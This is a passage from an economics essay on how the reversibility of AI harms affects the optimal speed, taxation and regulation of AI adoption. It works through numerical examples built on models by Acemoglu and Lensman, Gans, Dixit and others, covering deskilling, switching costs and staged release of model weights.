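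Suppose a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.5 with the new one (α = 1), a gain of 0.5. After a disaster, the new technology still produces 1.5 but does damage of 3 (δ = 2), for a net loss of 1.5 a year. With a discount rate of 6% and growth rates of 1% for the old technology and 3% for the new one, the forgone output from the old technology is worth 1/0.05 = 20, and the net losses are worth 1.5/0.03 = 50. The total loss from being unable to leave is therefore 70. If μ is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 70 × η, or 1.4η. The sector should adopt the new technology only if this is less than the gain of 0.5, so η must be below about 0.36.

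Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a sector that cannot switch back never will. Their condition is easy to extend to a sector that eventually escapes, by counting losses only until the escape. An escape after 20 years halves the total loss from 70 to about 35 and doubles the limit on η to about 0.71. An escape after five years reduces the total loss to about 11. The sector should then adopt even if it is certain to be stuck for those five years, and the same is true for any escape within about twelve and a half years.

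The extension also changes one of their most surprising results, that faster growth in the new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They reason that the technology's damage grows with its capabilities. In the example, this matters a great deal if the sector can never leave, but very little if it can.

| When a stuck sector can leave | Limit on η if the new technology grows 3% a year | Limit on η if it grows 5% a year |
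|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| After 20 years | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| After 5 years | None | None |

Precaution in this model means delay rather than a ban, because each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely and the new technology's advantage keeps growing. At 3% growth, a sector with an η of 0.5 should wait a little under three years, and one that certainly could never switch back should wait a little over eight.

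Acemoglu and Lensman's own illustration, in which the damage varies between sectors, has much longer delays. The new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows 3.8%. They assume, without offering evidence, that half of all sectors using the technology can never go back (η = 0.5). If most AI harms are only slow to reverse, the schedule would be much faster.

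The same assumption affects how high a tax should be. Companies adopt too early if other people bear part of the damage, and a tax on using the technology can correct this. Suppose η is 0.3 and companies in the example bear half the damage. The right tax is 0.30 a year if a stuck sector can never leave, but only about 0.04 if it can leave after five years. A government that mistook the five-year problem for a permanent one would set the tax about seven times as high as it should be.

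### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and points out that some harms can be discovered only through use. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change how people behave once millions use it. If a harm can be discovered only through use, delaying adoption doesn't help society learn about it.

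His model has two periods. In the first, society adopts AI to some degree *x*, from 0 (nobody uses it) to 1 (everybody does). Each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. Suppose the chance that it is harmful is 0.3, and that payoffs in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the first period is *x*, so wider use makes discovery more likely.

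If adoption is reversible, society stops using AI when it discovers harm and otherwise adopts it fully. The expected payoff is

0.1*x* + 0.9[0.7 − 0.6(1 − *x*)] = 0.09 + 0.64*x*.

The payoff rises with *x*, so full adoption is best. Only 0.10 of the 0.64 comes from the benefits of using AI in the first period. The other 0.54 is the value of finding out about the harm in time to stop.

If adoption is irreversible, society cannot stop when it discovers harm, and everyone who adopted early loses 2 in the second period. This subtracts 0.54*x*² from the payoff, which is then highest when *x* is 0.64/1.08, or about 0.59. The draft's printed formula contains an error that would make it 0.77. Some early use is still worthwhile because it reveals whether the rest of society should adopt too.

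Reversible adoption can make sense even for people who expect AI to do more harm than good. If the chance of harm is 0.36, each unit of use loses 0.08 on average in the first period. With no prospect of learning, the best level of adoption is zero. If society can learn through use, the best level is full adoption when it can reverse adoption and about 0.44 when it cannot.

Gans treats adoption as either freely reversible or completely irreversible, but most of the AI losses described so far fall in between. His model can include them if reversing each unit of adoption costs an amount *m*. The original example, with a 0.3 chance of harm, then has an expected payoff of

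0.09 + 0.64*x* − 0.27*mx*².

Full adoption remains best until *m* reaches about 1.19, which is more than the whole benefit of using AI for one period. Above that, the best level is 1.19/*m* until *m* reaches 2. The best level is then 0.59, and it stays there for higher values of *m* because at 2 reversal already costs as much as living with the harm. With more than two periods, the harm would last longer, so reversal could still be worthwhile at a higher cost.

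The result changes if laboratory tests can detect the harm. Suppose they have a 50% chance of doing so during the first period, however few people use the technology. Early use then yields 0.1 per unit but no extra information, and its expected reversal cost is 0.135*m*, so it is worthwhile only if *m* is below about 0.74. If adoption is irreversible, society should wait for the test results.

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about facts as well as theory, and economists had the same disagreement long before anyone applied it to AI. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished information that only development can produce from information that arrives independently of it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a site holds oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest case was more typical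 of environmental harm.

They also asked how much development it takes to produce the information, which matters at least as much for AI. Some doctors had to use detection software before anyone could learn how it affects their skill, but the Norwegian trial involved only 13. Such a small trial cannot show what happens when a whole profession stops practising a skill. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them. Where a few hundred users are enough to reveal a harm, such experiments seem clearly better than either waiting or adopting the technology everywhere.

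In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period. Regulators adjust the cap as they learn both from use and from the passage of time. Below the cap, the company decides for itself, so if it has private information that makes it more cautious than the regulator, it can go slower and keep the option of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that scaling up is irreversible, so their argument for a hard cap is weaker when a company can scale back down.

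### How small costs can justify waiting

Modest reversal costs may matter more than Gans's model might suggest, partly because uncertainty in the model disappears after one period. The price and quality of AI tools keep changing, so a user who switches today may want to switch back next year.

The economist Avinash Dixit studied this problem in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). A firm pays to enter a market and pays again to leave, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. It should enter only when the price is well above its break-even level, and leave only when the price is well below it. Between those two prices, it should keep doing what it is already doing. Dixit found that even small sunk costs, which the firm cannot recover, make this range surprisingly wide.

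When costs are small and discounting is slight, the yearly gain at which a user should switch is approximately

(1.5*K*σ²)^(1/3),

where *K* is the cost of switching in either direction and σ measures how much the yearly gain typically changes over a year. Suppose a company gains nothing from an AI tool today, but the yearly gain typically moves by $100,000 over twelve months. If switching costs $100,000 each way, the company should adopt the tool only when the gain reaches about $114,000 a year. If switching costs $1,000, it should still wait for a gain of about $25,000 a year. The cost has fallen by 99%, but the threshold has fallen by only 78%.

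In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly reached a similar conclusion about equipment that a firm can resell, but for less than it paid. A small gap between the purchase and resale prices can make a firm almost as cautious as if it could not resell at all. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher examined how this work on investment relates to Arrow and Fisher's option value.

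These results are a good reason to consider switching costs, but they don't justify long delays when those costs are small. A gain this volatile typically moves by $25,000 in about three weeks, while a move of $114,000 takes about 16 months. The company with the $1,000 cost sets a high threshold but may not have to wait long to see whether the tool meets it. The range of inaction also makes people slow to switch back. A hospital that has adopted a tool should keep it through a moderately bad year, for the same reason it was slow to buy it.

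### Catastrophes and blocked reversals

A temporary harm can still be terrible. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a separate rule for catastrophes, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. One of his reasons is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely but enormous disaster.

Under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, a sector that could escape after five years should adopt the technology regardless of its chance of being stuck (η) if the damage is moderate (δ = 2). If δ is 10, it should adopt only if η is below about 0.37, almost the same limit as for a permanent trap with δ = 2. Five years of very severe harm can therefore call for about as much caution as a milder permanent harm.

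Their condition also leaves out any damage that happens before a sector can react. Under it, a sector with an η of 0 stops using the new technology as soon as a disaster happens and so suffers no loss, which would not be true of a cyberattack that kills people in an afternoon. If the disaster also caused an immediate loss worth more than 25 years of the old technology's initial output, the sector in the example should not adopt yet, even if it could switch back at once.

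Whether people can reverse a change also matters less than whether they will. Suppose every school could remove its AI software within a month, but there is a 40% chance that no government would ever order it, because parents like the software and companies lobby to keep it. For a decision about adoption, η is then 0.4 rather than 0. This is above the limit of 0.36, so adoption would not be worthwhile. If politics merely delayed the order by five years, adoption would still be worthwhile.

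Sunstein notes that politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits are far off. Similarly, going back to working without AI lowers output at first, and the workers in Lambiotte's model often gave up practising too soon to benefit. So anyone who plans to adopt AI now and reverse later needs some reason to think the reversal will happen.

Koh and Sanguanmoo treat this as a problem of commitment. A regulator may announce a strict rule and then lose the incentive to enforce it as the technology spreads, and a company that expects this will behave accordingly. They design their adjustable cap so that the regulator would still choose to keep it at every later stage. A simpler safeguard is a permit that expires after, say, three years unless the government renews it. The expiry date shifts the burden of persuasion from those who want to remove the technology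 to those who want to keep it.

### Precautions that are hard to undo

Precaution can also commit people to something they later regret. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy, like the harms it is meant to prevent, may be irreversible. According to Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (2009), the economist Robert Pindyck found that, for this reason, greater uncertainty about the future cost of pollution strengthens the case for waiting before adopting a policy. For example, a power company that installs equipment to capture carbon dioxide can't easily sell it if the damage from pollution turns out to be small.

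So the same uncertainty is a reason both to pollute less and to put off paying for controls. Pommeret and Prieur modeled both effects and found that the result depends on how much the policy costs. With their preferred numbers, the best level of pollution was lower than it would have been without either irreversibility, which contradicted most earlier studies.

A hospital worried about deskilling faces both effects too. Suppose it can spend $300,000 on a simulation room, with no resale value, where radiologists practise without AI. There is a 50% chance that deskilling is serious, in which case a room built now is worth $1 million. If the hospital waits a year, it will know whether it needs the room, but a room built then would be worth only $600,000 because some of the best teachers will have retired.

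Building now is worth half of $1 million, minus $300,000, or $200,000 on average. Waiting is worth half of $300,000, or $150,000, so the hospital should build now. If a year's delay reduced the room's value only to $900,000, waiting would be worth $300,000 and would be better. But if the teachers would otherwise retire, and the hospital could keep them and rent simulators for the year for $60,000, it could then build the room only if necessary and still get its full value. That plan would be worth $290,000, more than either building now or simply waiting.

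Delay can also do irreversible harm. For example, a ban on detection software would have left in place some of the polyps that the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found with its help. Sunstein warns that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides of a problem and that regulation can cause them. His principle gives regulators no reason to ignore the harms of delay.

### Resilience and prevention

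In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with AI's harms, including unforeseen ones, rather than trying to prevent them all. They distrust policies that depend on predicting which systems will be dangerous. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile, because a failure at one company would affect everyone.

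Gans's model gives some support to this view. If better cybersecurity, retraining and social security reduce the damage from harmful AI from 3 to 2, the best level of adoption rises from 0.59 to full adoption, even if adoption is irreversible. Making adoption reversible would have strengthened the case for it by as much.

Gans also recommends funding research on types of AI other than the dominant one. If a harm turns out to come from the way current systems work, a regulator can only require companies to switch if an alternative exists. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the technology more than safety or efficiency did.

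Resilience helps least when people cannot recover and try again. Better hospitals reduce deaths from an engineered pandemic but cannot bring back the people who still die, and a ruler with permanent control of a society may not let it use the defences it built. Prevention is more valuable in these cases, even if it means giving up some useful applications.

The two approaches overlap. If an AI system deletes a hospital's records, a backup copy lets staff restore them in an afternoon, when the loss would otherwise be irreversible. Delay can also give people time to develop defences. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to harms that become easier to handle as safeguards improve, and in that case slower scaling is worthwhile because it allows time to build safeguards as well as to learn.

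### Matching the precaution to the loss

If nobody can undo a loss, money for repair is useless, and prevention has to come first. Prevention doesn't always require giving up the technology. A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own website, where it can withdraw access. In Gans's example, full use of the technology has an expected payoff of 0.73 if society can reverse it and 0.19 if society cannot. By starting with the website, the developer would find some problems while it could still withdraw access. It would not find every danger, because people who hold the weights can remove safeguards that the developer controls online.

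Hysteresis is a reason to monitor, because preventing a loss before the threshold is crossed is easier than repairing it afterwards. The hypothetical training programme needs three trainers to keep going but six to reopen. A manager who checks only whether the programme is open will see nothing wrong until the number of trainers falls below three. Counting the trainers and asking when each plans to retire would give several years' warning.

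Since the manager doesn't know the exact threshold, some margin is sensible, but it isn't always worth the price. Keeping a fourth trainer costs one salary a year. If the programme closes with two trainers left, reopening it takes four more trainers, who cost 12 salaries if they need three years to attract and teach a new class. Suppose the fourth trainer removes a 5% yearly chance of closure. That saves an expected 0.6 of a salary a year in reopening costs, so keeping the fourth trainer pays for itself only if the radiologists the programme would have trained in the meantime are worth at least another eight salaries.

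The natural remedy for switching costs is to make switching easier through common file formats, tests that run on any supplier's model, and contracts that guarantee customers their own data. Suppose these measures reduce the cost of leaving a supplier from $1 million to $600,000. A company with a 30% chance of having to leave within five years would then have an expected saving of $120,000. It may gain more than that even if it never leaves, because the most its supplier can overcharge it over those five years falls from $200,000 a year to $120,000 a year.

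A skill that is slow to rebuild needs a reserve of people who still practise it. Suppose the doctors at the clinic that does 100 colonoscopies a week switch the software off for one examination in ten. If the software raises the share of patients in whom they find an adenoma by two percentage points, this practice would lead them to miss adenomas in about ten people a year. Losing the software suddenly and taking 32 weeks to recover the skill would lead them to miss adenomas in about 96 people in total. Even if regular practice prevented the loss of skill entirely, it would prevent as many misses as it caused only if the clinic lost its software about once a decade. Practising on recorded examinations with the software's marks hidden would take some of the doctors' time but put no patients at risk, provided that it preserves the same skill.

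Reserves of data, such as a developer's original training text, are usually cheaper to maintain, since stored data doesn't fade as human memory does. Gans suggests a public library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that a forger could not later pass off an AI-generated document as an old one. A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date, so a false document registered in 2026 would carry a genuine 2026 timestamp. The library therefore has to register each record before convincing forgeries of it appear, because no one can backdate a timestamp.
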